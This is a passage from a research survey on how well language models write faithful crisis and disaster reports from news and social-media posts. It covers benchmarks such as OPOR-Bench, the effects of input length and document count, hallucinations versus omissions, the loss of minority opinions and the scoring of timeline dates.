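The researchers choose κ, which sets the balance between importance and credibility. If κ is 0.5 and the post about the full shelter has an importance of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.8, its score is 0.75. If the post about 40 deaths has an importance of 0.9 but a credibility of 0.3, the system discards it whatever the value of κ.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 4,659 Twitter conversations from four breaking-news events, in which journalists had labelled the opening tweets as rumours or not. The summaries had a 21 to 35 percent higher share of verified tweets than those from earlier systems. The system helped less early on. For tweets about police investigations, the share of verified tweets rose substantially over time, as the authorities confirmed or denied the first claims.

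Leaving out every unverified claim can hide important news. In March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar, and a high-rise collapsed in distant Bangkok although the rest of the city had little structural damage. Douglas and colleagues use this example to show how a true report can look implausible. A system that compared the first posts about the tower with the damage expected in the region might well have rejected them.

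They propose keeping such posts but separating them. Their system divides posts into four groups, using a plausibility of 3 out of 5 and a confidence of 50 out of 100 as the boundaries, and writes a report on each group:

| | Model confident in its rating | Model unsure of its rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible post | use in the first briefing | monitor or verify |
| Implausible post | check for a rumour or a local exception | set aside for now |

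The Bangkok tower would probably belong in the lower left cell. Douglas and colleagues sometimes describe this group as claims that users express confidently, but the score they define measures the model's confidence in its own rating, so a hesitant post can end up in the same cell as a confident one.

The researchers tried the system on posts about six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021. A small model, Gemma 2 9B, rated each post three times, and the system averaged the ratings. The model's confidence was often 100 percent, which Douglas and colleagues attribute to language models' known tendency to overstate certainty. The reports on the four groups differed noticeably for some earthquakes and hardly at all for others. The study didn't test whether the reports were accurate or helped anyone make a better decision, so it supports the design only as a reasonable idea. The system also needs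 an independent estimate of the damage. The US Geological Survey provides one for earthquakes, but comparable data may not exist for a flood or a factory explosion.

A person can check some of the doubtful posts. In the setup that dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) study, a language model passes the tweets it is least confident about to a disaster manager, up to the number the manager has time to read. This makes sense for ambiguous posts but could miss the Bangkok tower, because a model may be very confident that a true post is implausible. The manager should therefore also see implausible posts that would matter a great deal if true.

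Attribution is the best choice for an important claim that nobody has yet been able to check. "One user claimed 40 deaths, but the latest news article gives 12" is faithful to both documents and lets readers judge each figure for themselves. But a report that included every stray claim with an attribution would spread rumours and bury the facts. It can usually leave out rumours that are trivial or that better sources have already refuted.

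What counts as true also depends on the section of the report. In OPOR-Bench, the prompt for the opinion section includes an instruction to use direct excerpts from posts where possible. If thousands of people believe that the authorities are hiding 40 deaths, leaving out that belief would make the opinion section less faithful. But giving 40 as the death toll in the summary would still be an error.

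The main tests handle hedged claims badly. A record has no field for rumours, so a judge comparing a summary with it may mistake a rumoured 40 deaths for a wrong death toll. Checking claims against the documents works better if the checker keeps "one user claimed" as part of the claim. The guidelines of LT4CPR's competition include a score for whether a system labels its confidence in a statement the same way as the reference report does, but according to Kumar, the official scoring program doesn't calculate it.

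### Answers from memory

A model may know about a disaster from its training data, which makes it hard to tell whether a good score reflects its use of the documents or what it already knew. In *DynamicBench*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models write reports on subjects such as the semiconductor industry and the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, with and without documents from the web and a collection of company reports. To measure accuracy, their system turns the main details of each report into questions and answers, searches the same kinds of sources, and checks whether the results agree with those answers.

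| Model | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.3% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.1% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 15.3% |
| LongWriter | 68.0% | 45.0% |
| Suri | 43.9% | 51.7% |

GPT-4o got 58.2 percent of the checked details right without documents and 63.4 percent with them. A researcher who saw only the second score might conclude that the model had read its sources well, when it could have produced much of the report from memory. OPOR-Bench also used GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models, and its events were well known enough to have Wikipedia pages.

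The size of the effect may be quite different in crisis reports. DynamicBench covers broad subjects over several years, and a model is more likely to know about the World Cup than about the damage from one flood. Its accuracy score also does not measure how much a report leaves out. LongWriter, a model built to write very long texts, had the highest accuracy without documents but scored only 45.4 percent for completeness. Having the right material is not always enough, since both LongWriter and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when they received documents.

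Memory of the training data is a more serious problem for a benchmark than for a model in use. On the first day of a new flood, a model can't supply the death toll from memory, because the flood was not in its training data. A model that scores well on old disasters by recalling them may do worse on new ones. Memory can also cause errors in a daily report on an old disaster. If the model adds the final death toll of Cyclone Idai to a report for the cyclone's second day, the figure is correct, but nobody could have known it then.

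Kumar's results suggest that this was not a major problem in that study, even though the disasters took place years before the models came out. Between 85 and 90 percent of the figures in the machine reports on the three main disasters also appeared in that day's posts, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked by hand were real. The figures that did not appear in the posts may have come from memory, calculation or invention.

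Researchers could measure the role of memory in OPOR-Bench by giving each model only the name of the event and scoring its report as usual. If the score for causes hardly dropped, that score would be weak evidence of how well the model reads its sources about causes. A second test could change a detail in every document, for example by replacing 12 deaths with 14. A faithful model would write 14, but a model that wrote 12 would get full marks for that detail because it matched the original record, even though it contradicted every document.

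## Whether longer inputs make reports less faithful

A model may write a poor report on a crisis because its input was too long, or because the facts were hard to put together when scattered across many documents that repeat or contradict each other. An aid agency should give the model fewer documents if length is the problem, but if scattered information is the problem, this could make the report worse by removing the only article that gives the cause of the crisis.

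Longer inputs usually contain more contradictions, because a bigger disaster produces more of both text and contradictions. OPOR-Bench includes real crises of very different sizes, so it is a natural place to look for an effect of length, but it is poorly suited to separating that effect from the effect of contradictions.

### Volume and scores in OPOR-Bench

All five models tested on OPOR-Bench have context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, so the average source collection, at about 32,500 tokens, fills at most about a quarter of the window.

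Yu and colleagues correlated each section's score with the number of documents. They used the number of articles for the title and summary, which depend mainly on news, and the number of posts for the timeline and opinion section. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in scores that a linear relationship with the number of documents accounts for.

| Section | Volume measured in | Correlation | Squared |
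|---|---|---|---|
| Title | articles | -0.03 | 0.1% |
| Summary | articles | -0.14 | 1.9% |
| Timeline | posts | +0.21 | 4.6% |
| Opinion | posts | -0.44 | 19.5% |

The judge scores the title and summary against the structured record, so these scores best show whether facts such as the date and the death toll are correct. The number of articles explains less than 2 percent of the variation in either score. Yu and colleagues take the negative correlations as a sign of information overload, but the correlations for these two sections are too weak to support much of a conclusion.

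A straight line can miss a curved relationship, however. When the researchers grouped events by number of articles, the title and summary scores were highest for events with 10 to 20 articles. If scores rise up to that range and then fall, the squared correlations could understate how much the number of articles matters.

Even so, this is not a good reason to discard the twenty-first article. The number of articles depends on how many sources Wikipedia's editors cited, and a page with 50 citations probably describes a more complicated event than a page with 15. A summary of a more complicated event is more likely to miss something because there are more parties and consequences to report, and removing articles would not reduce their number.

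The correlation for the opinion section is much stronger. Yu and colleagues also report that the contrast between better timelines and worse opinion sections becomes pronounced at about 700 posts. But the opinion score might fall for at least three reasons even if the model processed 1,000 posts as well as 100.

First, the number of posts varies by type of event. Wildfires average 768 posts and earthquakes 761, while traffic accidents average 275 and political crises 114. Low scores for events with many posts may therefore be due to the type of event, such as wildfires, rather than the length of the input.

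Second, the judge has to identify the main topics from the same posts, because it has no record of public opinion to check against. A large collection may therefore cause errors in the judge's assessment as well as in the report.

Third, the prompt asks for two or three key viewpoints from ordinary users and the same number from institutions, however many posts there are. To score 5 for topics, the section must capture all the key topics and controversies. A larger discussion probably has more of these, so the report would leave more out even if every sentence were faithful.

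The correlation is therefore weak evidence that long inputs cause hallucinations. A better test would vary only the number of posts. It would give a model 100, 400 and 700 posts about the same event, and compare all three opinion sections with one list of topics that people had drawn up in advance.

### Accidents and natural disasters

All five models scored higher on human-caused crises than on natural disasters, with industrial and traffic accidents at the top and floods and wildfires at the bottom. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the clearer structure of information about accidents.

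The number of articles can't explain the difference, because it is similar for all four types:

| Type of event | Average articles | Average posts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents | 15.2 | 342 |
| Traffic accidents | 16.5 | 275 |
| Floods | 14.0 | 551 |
| Wildfires | 16.9 | 768 |

Floods and wildfires have the lowest scores even though they fall within the supposedly ideal range of 10 to 20 articles. This favours the explanation based on structure, but the number of posts may still be a cause. Natural disasters average about 511 posts and human-caused crises about 310, when each type is weighted by its number of events. The comparison between types uses scores for the whole report, including the opinion section, whose score falls as posts increase.

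Comparing only the titles and summaries would help, because the posts matter much less to them. Yu and colleagues also did not measure structure directly, which they could do by counting how many articles state the cause of each event, or how many different death tolls the articles give. If these counts predicted the scores better than the number of documents did, the explanation would be much more convincing.

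### Where the important documents are

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by changing the input while keeping the task the same. An early concern was that models pay less attention to the middle of a long text. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also makes summaries less faithful.

Researchers had models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 summarise sets of news articles and scientific texts, mostly with five documents or sections in each set. A small model trained to check claims compared every sentence of a summary with every document. The researchers then assigned each sentence to the document that supported it best. This kept a document from getting a low score just because the summary said little about it.

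On four of the six datasets, sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than sentences about the first or last. The researchers also had GPT-4o summarise the same documents with the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end. The order hardly mattered on MultiNews, a collection of news articles, where the faithfulness scores were 90.0, 89.0 and 90.6 respectively. On SummHay, which has 100 documents and about 88,000 words per set, the model did far better when the important documents came last, scoring 84.6, compared with 62.7 when they came first and 66.5 when they were in the middle.

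Wan and colleagues also added documents one at a time. On scientific papers, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered, perhaps because the models began to focus on the end of the text. On MultiNews, faithfulness rose steadily for most models. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, since each added document may contain support for a sentence in the summary. But the result is not evidence that adding a few more news articles makes a summary less faithful.

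These models are old, and the exact pattern may not apply to newer ones. Even in 2024 it varied between models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on SummHay's middle documents than on the others. The experiment still shows that an average score can depend on the order of the documents. A researcher can easily check this by shuffling the articles and generating the report again.

### Similar documents and unrelated ones

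The benchmark *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, August 2026) separates the effect of input length from the effect of similarity between documents. It uses 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals, each with its answer in one document. The researchers added two or four other documents to the input, which were either on the same topic but without the answer, or chosen without regard to topic. Each added document was 10 to 40 pages long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as judged by an LLM.

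| Documents in the input | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right one alone | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| with 2 random documents | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| with 2 similar documents | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| with 4 random documents | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| with 4 similar documents | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Adding four random documents roughly tripled the length of the input but lowered GPT-5 mini's score by only 1.5 percentage points, while adding four similar ones lowered it by 5.6 points. When Luo and colleagues combined the results for two and four documents, the difference between similar and random ones was statistically significant for this model (p = 0.016). Gemini 3.5 Flash barely got worse under any condition, and Grok 4.3 did worse with similar documents than with random ones only when there were four.

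The effect is small, and the researchers ran each test only once. The lengths also didn't match exactly, since the inputs with four similar documents had about 6 percent more text than those with four random ones. Similarity is a plausible cause of the extra errors, but these results don't establish it.

The sources for a crisis report are almost all similar documents, and they are harder to handle than those in MUDDLE, where Luo and colleagues removed any added document that might contain the answer. In the flood example, the first-day article gives a death toll, but it is the outdated figure of 7. A model has to find both this article and the one with the updated figure, then work out which is more recent, which MUDDLE doesn't test.

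### Hundreds of short posts

Finding one answer in a long text is also a different task from describing what hundreds of people think. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested the latter with 470 questions about collections of 10 to 1,000 tweets. People had already labelled the tweets for features such as emotion, topic and stance, so a program could calculate the right answers. The models received only the text and had to answer without explaining their reasoning.

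The questions were of four kinds:

- *existence*: whether any of the tweets express anger
- *comparison*: whether tweets expressing love make up more than 30 percent
- *counting*: how many tweets are positive
- *calculation*: what percentage express both sadness and anger

The three commercial models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast. On the datasets where each tweet has a single label, their average F1 score was 0.887 for existence but only 0.553 for comparison. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if "yes" and "no" were equally common answers. A report's claim that most users blame the council is a comparison.

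Counting was also inaccurate. On the same datasets, the typical error was about 25 percent of the size of the collection, or about 100 posts in a collection of 400. On two of the eight datasets, GPT-5.4 Mini's numerical answers were less accurate than giving the same well-chosen number every time.

On yes-or-no questions, the commercial models and the largest open ones did only slightly worse as the collections grew. All the models made more numerical errors once there were more than 500 tweets. OPOR-Bench's average of 401 posts is below that point, but its averages for wildfires and earthquakes are well above it. This makes it more plausible that the models really describe opinion less accurately in large collections, although the two studies measure different things and the similarity between 500 and 700 may be a coincidence.

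Shi and colleagues used cheaper models and did not let them reason at length or run code. They describe their results as a likely lower bound on what is possible. The strongest evidence on more capable models comes from *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), which tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

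Chen and colleagues chose eight tasks that every model could do well on a single item, such as deciding whether a review was positive. They kept only the items that all the models got right individually. Then they put between 2 and 2,000 of these items into one prompt and asked for a total. Averaged over all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 gave the correct total 81.8 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.3 percent. All the models got noticeably worse above 200 items, and none exceeded 40 percent at 1,000 items or more.

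To test whether length was responsible, the researchers padded each item with irrelevant sentences about green grass and blue sky. The average item grew from 136 to 326 tokens, but the success rate hardly changed. Across all the tests, success correlated at -0.61 with the number of items and -0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with the same number of items, length had almost no relationship with success.

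This suggests that the number of separate items a model has to read and combine matters more than the number of words. The OPOR-Bench results also fit this explanation. The articles for an average event total 15,000 tokens and the posts 17,000, but there are 21 times as many posts as articles. Scores were only weakly related to the number of articles and much more strongly related to the number of posts.

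This applies only partly to reports. Chen and colleagues counted a total of 249 as a failure if the right answer was 250, whereas a report that says "most users" would still be correct if the count were off by one. The padding was also easy to recognise as irrelevant, while background on earlier floods in a long article might be harder to ignore. That experiment tested only the open models and the cheaper commercial ones.

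Users also get little warning when a model skips items. In one version of the test, the models had to label every item before giving the total. In 171 of 4,620 runs, a model labelled only the first few items, nearly always when there were 500 or more. It suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those runs. An analyst who gives a model 1,000 posts could therefore receive a confident description of public opinion based on only some of them.

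### Writing in one pass or section by section

One possible remedy is to write each section separately, so that the model can focus on the documents relevant to that section. Yu and colleagues compared this with writing the whole report at once. The figures below are averages over the five models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Section | All at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 4.39 | 4.15 |
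| Summary | 3.58 | 3.47 |
| Timeline | 2.52 | 2.65 |
| Opinion | 3.76 | 3.81 |
| Suggestions | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Overall | 3.65 | 3.61 |

Writing the whole report at once gave better titles and summaries, while writing the sections separately gave better timelines and slightly better accounts of opinion. The timelines improved in how they described the main developments, where the score rose from 3.79 to 4.05. The score for the dates of the phases stayed at about 1.25.

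These results suggest that input length is not the main problem. In the section-by-section version, the model wrote the title and summary from the news articles alone, which cut its input by about half. If long inputs were to blame, the title and summary scores should have risen, but both fell. Leaving out the news also cut the input for the opinion section by about half, but that section's score rose by only 0.05. It still had to cover the same number of posts.

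The two methods also used different instructions, which could explain part of the difference. For example, only the separate prompt for the summary set a limit of about 150 words. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, each method still scored higher in the same sections, but writing section by section scored higher overall, by 4.02 to 3.94. There is therefore better evidence that each method works better for some sections than that either method is best overall. Yu and colleagues suggest combining them, for instance by writing the title and summary together from all the documents and the other sections separately.

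### Summarising in stages

Another remedy is to summarise each document and then merge the summaries, or to keep a running summary and update it with each new document. Both methods reduce how much text a model processes at once.

In the 2024 experiments by Wan and colleagues, both methods made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful than an ordinary prompt did on every dataset. The running summary tended to keep the first document's account or switch to the last one's. In a crisis report, this could mean keeping an early death toll or leaving out the cause when a later article doesn't repeat it. Telling the model to focus on the beginning or end of the documents helped somewhat, but the model often failed to follow an instruction to focus on the middle.

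More recent evidence from a different field supports the same conclusion. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested ways for AI agents to answer questions about long records of earlier work. The open model Qwen3-32B answered 65.0 percent of 2,496 questions correctly when it read the full record, but only 36.1 percent when it relied on a rolling summary.

Neither study tested crisis reports or the best current models. Still, summarising in stages looks like a poor choice when the documents fit comfortably into a model's input, as they do for the average event in OPOR-Bench. It makes more sense when they don't fit, because the alternative is to leave some out.

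### Filtering and counting

Filtering can remove irrelevant documents before the model starts to write. The results from MUDDLE suggest that this helps less than one might expect, because the documents easiest to filter out are also the least harmful. For a report on a flood, a keyword search will reject an article about football but keep an outdated article about the flood.

Filtering can also remove evidence that the model needs. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 65.0 percent of questions about an agent's past work when it saw the full record, 46.1 percent when it saw only passages from a keyword search, and 36.5 percent when it saw only passages that a program chose by similarity of meaning. Such questions may need unusually complete evidence, but a report that has to cover causes, damage and public opinion does too.

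For the opinion section, it is probably better to have a model label every post and a program count the labels than to discard most of the posts. Bertsch and colleagues suggested this approach for similar lists. If the model labels 95 percent of 400 posts correctly, the count for any category will be off by at most 20, whereas models that counted tweets in a single step were typically off by about 100. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the model would mislabel more real posts with sarcasm or mixed feelings.

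Giving a model calculated results as well as retrieved evidence has helped on other tasks. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* proposes a system that does this, TallyMem, which raised Qwen3-32B's score from 65.0 to 71.1 percent on the questions about agents' work, and from 39.2 to 49.0 percent on 776 questions about the history of software projects.

Anyone who tests a filter should check the report against the full source collection, including the documents the filter removed. Suppose a filter drops the third-day article about the flood. A report of 7 deaths with no mention of the dam gate would then match the remaining documents, and anyone who checked only those would wrongly credit the filter with making the report faithful.

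## Which errors these reports make: inventions, omissions and wrong dates

Each of the three tests detects some kinds of error and misses others, so a researcher who uses only one can misjudge which errors are common. The table compares the tests on six errors that a crisis report might contain.

| Error | Comparison with a structured record | Claims checked against the documents | Count of important facts |
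|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | only if the record has a field for it | yes | no |
| Distorted fact | only if the record has a field for it | yes | only if the correct version is on the list |
| Wrong attribution | rarely | yes, if the claim keeps the speaker's name | rarely |
| Overgeneralised opinion | no | only if the checker counts the posts | rarely |
| Omission | only if the record has a field for it | no | yes, if the fact is on the list |
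| Wrong date | yes, for dates in the record | yes, if a document gives the date | only if the date is on the list |

The error rates are hard to compare because studies usually measure inventions as a share of the report's statements and omissions as a share of the facts the report was expected to include. Even so, the evidence suggests that models leave out important facts more often than they make facts up. When a statement is unfaithful, the model has often exaggerated a claim in the source documents or left out who made it.

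### How often models invent facts

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, reported that up to 75 percent of the content in models' summaries of multiple documents was hallucinated. The researchers counted much more than inventions as hallucination, so the figure doesn't mean that the models made up most of what they wrote.

They used two sets of artificial documents, news articles and conversations, each about 750 words long. Another team had generated the documents from lists of facts, so the researchers knew which facts each one contained. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, between 2 and 10 documents and asked for a list of bullet points on one subtopic. GPT-4o mini then compared the bullet points with the known facts:

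hallucination rate = bullet points that match no known fact on the subtopic ÷ all bullet points

The highest hallucination rate on conversations was 75 percent. On news, the rates ranged from about 20 to 45 percent. True statements about another subtopic and vague opening remarks also counted as hallucinations.

Belem and colleagues then read by hand more than 700 bullet points from summaries of two documents. An error could be of several kinds. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors on news, 62 percent were too general or otherwise uninformative, 53 percent broke the instructions, for example by covering another subtopic, and 22 percent distorted a detail. None was a fabrication. Across all five models, fabrications made up at most 9 percent of the errors on news.

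Only distortions and fabrications count as hallucinations here. If 30 percent of a model's bullet points failed the test and 22 percent of those distorted a detail, about 7 percent of all its bullet points would be unfaithful. That would still be too many for a relief agency, but far below 75 percent.

Errors were more common towards the end of the summaries. This may be partly because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with one or two general lessons, which matched no known fact. The first few bullet points were also less accurate than the ones just after them, because the models often began with broad statements. The higher error rate at the end is therefore weak evidence that models invent more as they go on.

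In another test, the researchers asked the models to summarize a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79 percent. A fixed template for crisis reports could cause the same problem. If every report must explain the cause of the crisis, a model may invent one on the first day of a flood, when nobody knows the cause yet.

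### Lost attributions in a newsroom test

These models are now old, and the documents were artificial. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested newer tools on real documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Their collection had 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers.

The tools were ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that cites passages from the documents a user uploads. Each tool answered five questions, ranging from one about the main arguments for a ban to one requesting specific testimony with page numbers. The researchers repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted at most 100.

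| Tool | Answers | Answers with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) |

Overall, 12 of the 40 answers contained a hallucination, and most of those contained several. (One passage in the paper swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the rates are the same.)

Most of the errors were unsupported descriptions or opinions presented as facts, rather than invented names or numbers. For example, the tools described a filing as "intended for legal practitioners", which the documents did not support, and turned a senator's view from a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Hagar and colleagues call presenting opinions as facts "attribution drift".

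However, several hallucinations contained made-up quotations, and one ChatGPT answer presented the ban as a response to Chinese policy, which the cited document didn't mention. The researchers rated 14 percent of the hallucinations as alarming, their most serious category.

The exact rates are uncertain because one person judged all the answers, which covered a single topic. There were so few answers that NotebookLM's advantage could easily be due to chance. Hagar and colleagues describe the results as directional. The rates are shares of whole answers, so they can't be compared with the earlier study's share of bad bullet points.

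Attribution drift matters in a crisis because many early claims come from people with an interest in the outcome. Suppose a union says that the dam's owner skipped inspections, and the report states as fact that this caused the flood. If the record lists only "failure of a dam gate" as the cause, it can't show that the claim about inspections is disputed. Someone checking the report against the documents will find the problem only if they look at who made the claim.

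### What is known about models from 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. One of its five datasets contains sets of news articles about the same event. Annotators rated human and model summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what wrote them.

On a sample of 24 news summaries, the human versions scored 0.32 points higher for faithfulness than the average model's and 0.38 higher for informativeness. Those human summaries might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also paid people to write new ones. With the new summaries, the gaps grew to 0.38 and 0.44.

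These are differences between ratings, so they don't measure how many statements were wrong. Liu and colleagues also measured the summaries' factual accuracy with four automatic methods, including FActScore and VeriScore, that use outside sources. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' average on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers checked the news summaries against the articles alone, the human ones still scored no lower than the models' average.

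Liu and colleagues add that models' errors are often subtle, such as a changed quantity, reversed cause and effect, or events in the wrong order. They are common in claims that combine or interpret information, and a crisis report has to make such claims constantly.

The closest evidence on crisis reports comes from Kumar's machine-written reports, in which 10 to 15 percent of the figures did not appear in that day's posts. The models did not necessarily invent all of these figures.

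### What models leave out

While developing a system that writes timelines from news, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *NTS-CoT*, had volunteers check summaries for inventions and omissions. The volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6 percent of 1,500 summaries of single articles, and omissions in 23.7 percent of another 300 summaries that each combined the news about one date.

The two figures don't show that inventions are more common than omissions, because they describe different summaries, and a summary with one error counted the same as a summary with five. The researchers' main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. If the same model wrote these summaries, newer models probably do better.

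Belem and colleagues provide a better comparison because they measured both problems in the same summaries. In one version of their test, models had to report only facts that at least two documents shared. GPT-4o left out between 13 and 33 percent of these facts, depending on the documents. The researchers also examined 39 of its errors on news in this version and found that about 9 percent distorted a detail and none was a fabrication. GPT-4o therefore appears to have left facts out much more often than it misstated them.

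As the number of documents rose from 2 to 10, the models generally reported a smaller share of the facts, but for most models the share of bad bullet points changed by no more than about 5 percentage points. More documents contain more facts, and the models did not write enough extra bullet points to cover them. If other models behave the same way, adding articles to a crisis report's sources is more likely to increase omissions than inventions.

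A word limit may force the model to leave out facts that are in the documents, and the researcher then has to decide which facts the report should have included.

A missing qualification can be as harmful as a false statement. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that a summary can omit a condition that changes the meaning even when the source supports every statement in it. If an article says that a bridge is open only to emergency vehicles, a summary that says "the bridge is open" could send ordinary drivers to a roadblock. A strict checker might reject that sentence, but a lenient one would accept it because the words "bridge" and "open" appear in the article.

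### Whose opinions disappear

Minority views are especially easy to lose in a summary of hundreds of posts. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion was in the minority. Several models summarised all 1,000 opinions, and the researchers scored how well the summaries represented each group. Every model scored lower on the minority opinions.

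Some difference is reasonable, because a short summary should spend more words on an opinion that 600 people share than on one that 20 people share. The result would be more worrying if minority opinions received less than their proportional share or disappeared. The result covers only two questions, so the difference may be larger or smaller on other subjects.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes two ways a summary can treat a group unfairly. In inclusion bias, the summary systematically leaves the group out. In hallucination bias, it invents statements or attributes statements to the wrong group. A model may also underrepresent people for reasons unrelated to their views, such as their place in a debate's speaking order. The order in which a program lists social media posts could have the same effect.

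The paper describes a study in which summaries of social media opinions favoured left-of-centre positions. The study tested GPT-2, BART and T5, which are far too old to show what current models do. Researchers could repeat the study with a new model by giving the model equal numbers of posts from each side and checking whether its summary treats both sides equally.

The report's template can cause such omissions too. OPOR-Bench asks for only two or three viewpoints from ordinary users. Suppose 12 of 400 posts about the flood come from wheelchair users who can't enter the shelter because it has steps. That is 3 percent of the posts, so a model that picks the most common viewpoints will leave their complaint out, although the town could fix the problem within hours. A separate section for rare but urgent needs would solve this better than a general instruction to be fair to minorities.

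### Which errors do the most harm

Leaving out a fact does less harm when readers expect it, because they can notice that it's missing and look for it elsewhere. They have no such warning when a fact is wrong. For facts that every crisis report should contain, such as the death toll, a wrong value is therefore usually worse than a missing one.

Leaving out a fact often does more harm than inventing one when readers don't expect the fact and so won't look for it. If the flood report mentioned steps at the shelter that didn't exist, someone might make an unnecessary phone call, but leaving out real steps could keep people who can't climb them from a safe place to sleep.

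Attempts to reduce inventions can increase omissions. Belem and colleagues tried several simple methods of removing bad bullet points from model-written summaries. The methods cut the hallucination rate by up to 7 percentage points but also removed up to 6 percent of the relevant information. Keeping only the first five bullet points worked best, but it raised F1 by at most 2.5 points.

Liu and colleagues had the 2026 models review and revise their own drafts. Annotators preferred the human summaries for faithfulness 68 percent of the time before the revision and 64 percent afterwards. For informativeness, the figure fell only from 71 to 69 percent. The researchers suspect that the models deleted statements in which they had low confidence, sometimes removing important content. Unless omissions are measured before and after such a step, a report that has merely become shorter may seem to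 have improved.

### Why the phase dates in OPOR-Bench were almost all wrong

In OPOR-Bench, models usually did fairly well on the date of the disaster, but they averaged 1.25 out of 5 on the four phase dates, which means they got about 6 percent of those dates right.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness in temporal reasoning. To find the dates, a model has to identify turning points in a trend, which is harder than copying a date from an article. This is plausible, because no article is likely to report that attention peaked on 6 May, so the model would have to work it out from hundreds of posts. Models are bad at counting posts, and all five did about equally badly on the dates.

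But the prompts may not have made it clear that the models should give these dates. The published prompt for writing the timeline on its own calls for three phases and a paragraph on each, covering the main events and changes in opinion. It doesn't require start or end dates. The paper abbreviates the timeline instructions in the prompt for writing the whole report at once, so those may have been more explicit. The prompts also had room for sample reports, which the paper doesn't print and which may have included dates.

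A model could follow the published instructions well and still score 1. For the flood, it might write that anger turned towards the dam's owner after the police arrested an engineer, which describes the peak without dating it. Yu and colleagues would then partly be measuring whether the model guessed what the judge wanted.

The scoring is also potentially very strict. The rubric requires a timeline to reflect or align with the reference dates, but has no rule on how many days' difference is acceptable. Suppose the students and a model dated the discussion of the flood like this:

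| | Early phase begins | Peak begins | Decline begins | Decline ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3 May | 6 May | 10 May | 24 May |
| Model | 3 May | 5 May | 11 May | 23 May |

The model gets one of the four dates right and scores 2 if the dates have to match exactly, but it gets all four right and scores 5 if they can be off by a day. Yu and colleagues don't report how often two students independently chose the same day, which would show how much precision is reasonable to expect. The end of a decline seems especially hard to date, since interest usually fades gradually.

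The scores also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o gave the average of 1.25, but DeepSeek-V3 gave the same reports about 2.9, which would mean that almost half of the dates were right. GPT-4o's scores are more credible because they agreed better with those of three human experts, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.80, against 0.18 for DeepSeek-V3. However, those experts had also designed the scoring criteria, so their agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it applied the rubric as they intended, but not that the models had a fair chance of meeting it.

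### Evidence from news timelines

Research on news timelines gives some idea of how well systems do when asked for dates. A system reads many articles on a subject, chooses the most important dates and summarises what happened on each. Researchers compare these dates with an expert timeline and calculate Date F1, which combines the share of the system's dates that are in the expert timeline with the share of the experts' dates that the system found.

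Lyu and colleagues measured Date F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.31 on a dataset of crisis news and 0.41 to 0.55 on Timeline17, another collection of news timelines. *Unfolding the Headline* (2025) found a similar pattern with systems that search the web. On crisis news, a model that was only asked for a timeline scored 0.182, while a system that repeatedly generated new questions about the event and searched for the answers scored 0.323.

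Temporal reasoning in language models can't be the only cause of these low scores. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, an older program that selects sentences without a large language model scored 0.302 on crisis news, almost the same as their own system's 0.305. Both may have struggled because experts disagree about which days of a crisis matter, just as assessors disagree about nuggets. A correct date can also lower the score if the experts left it out.

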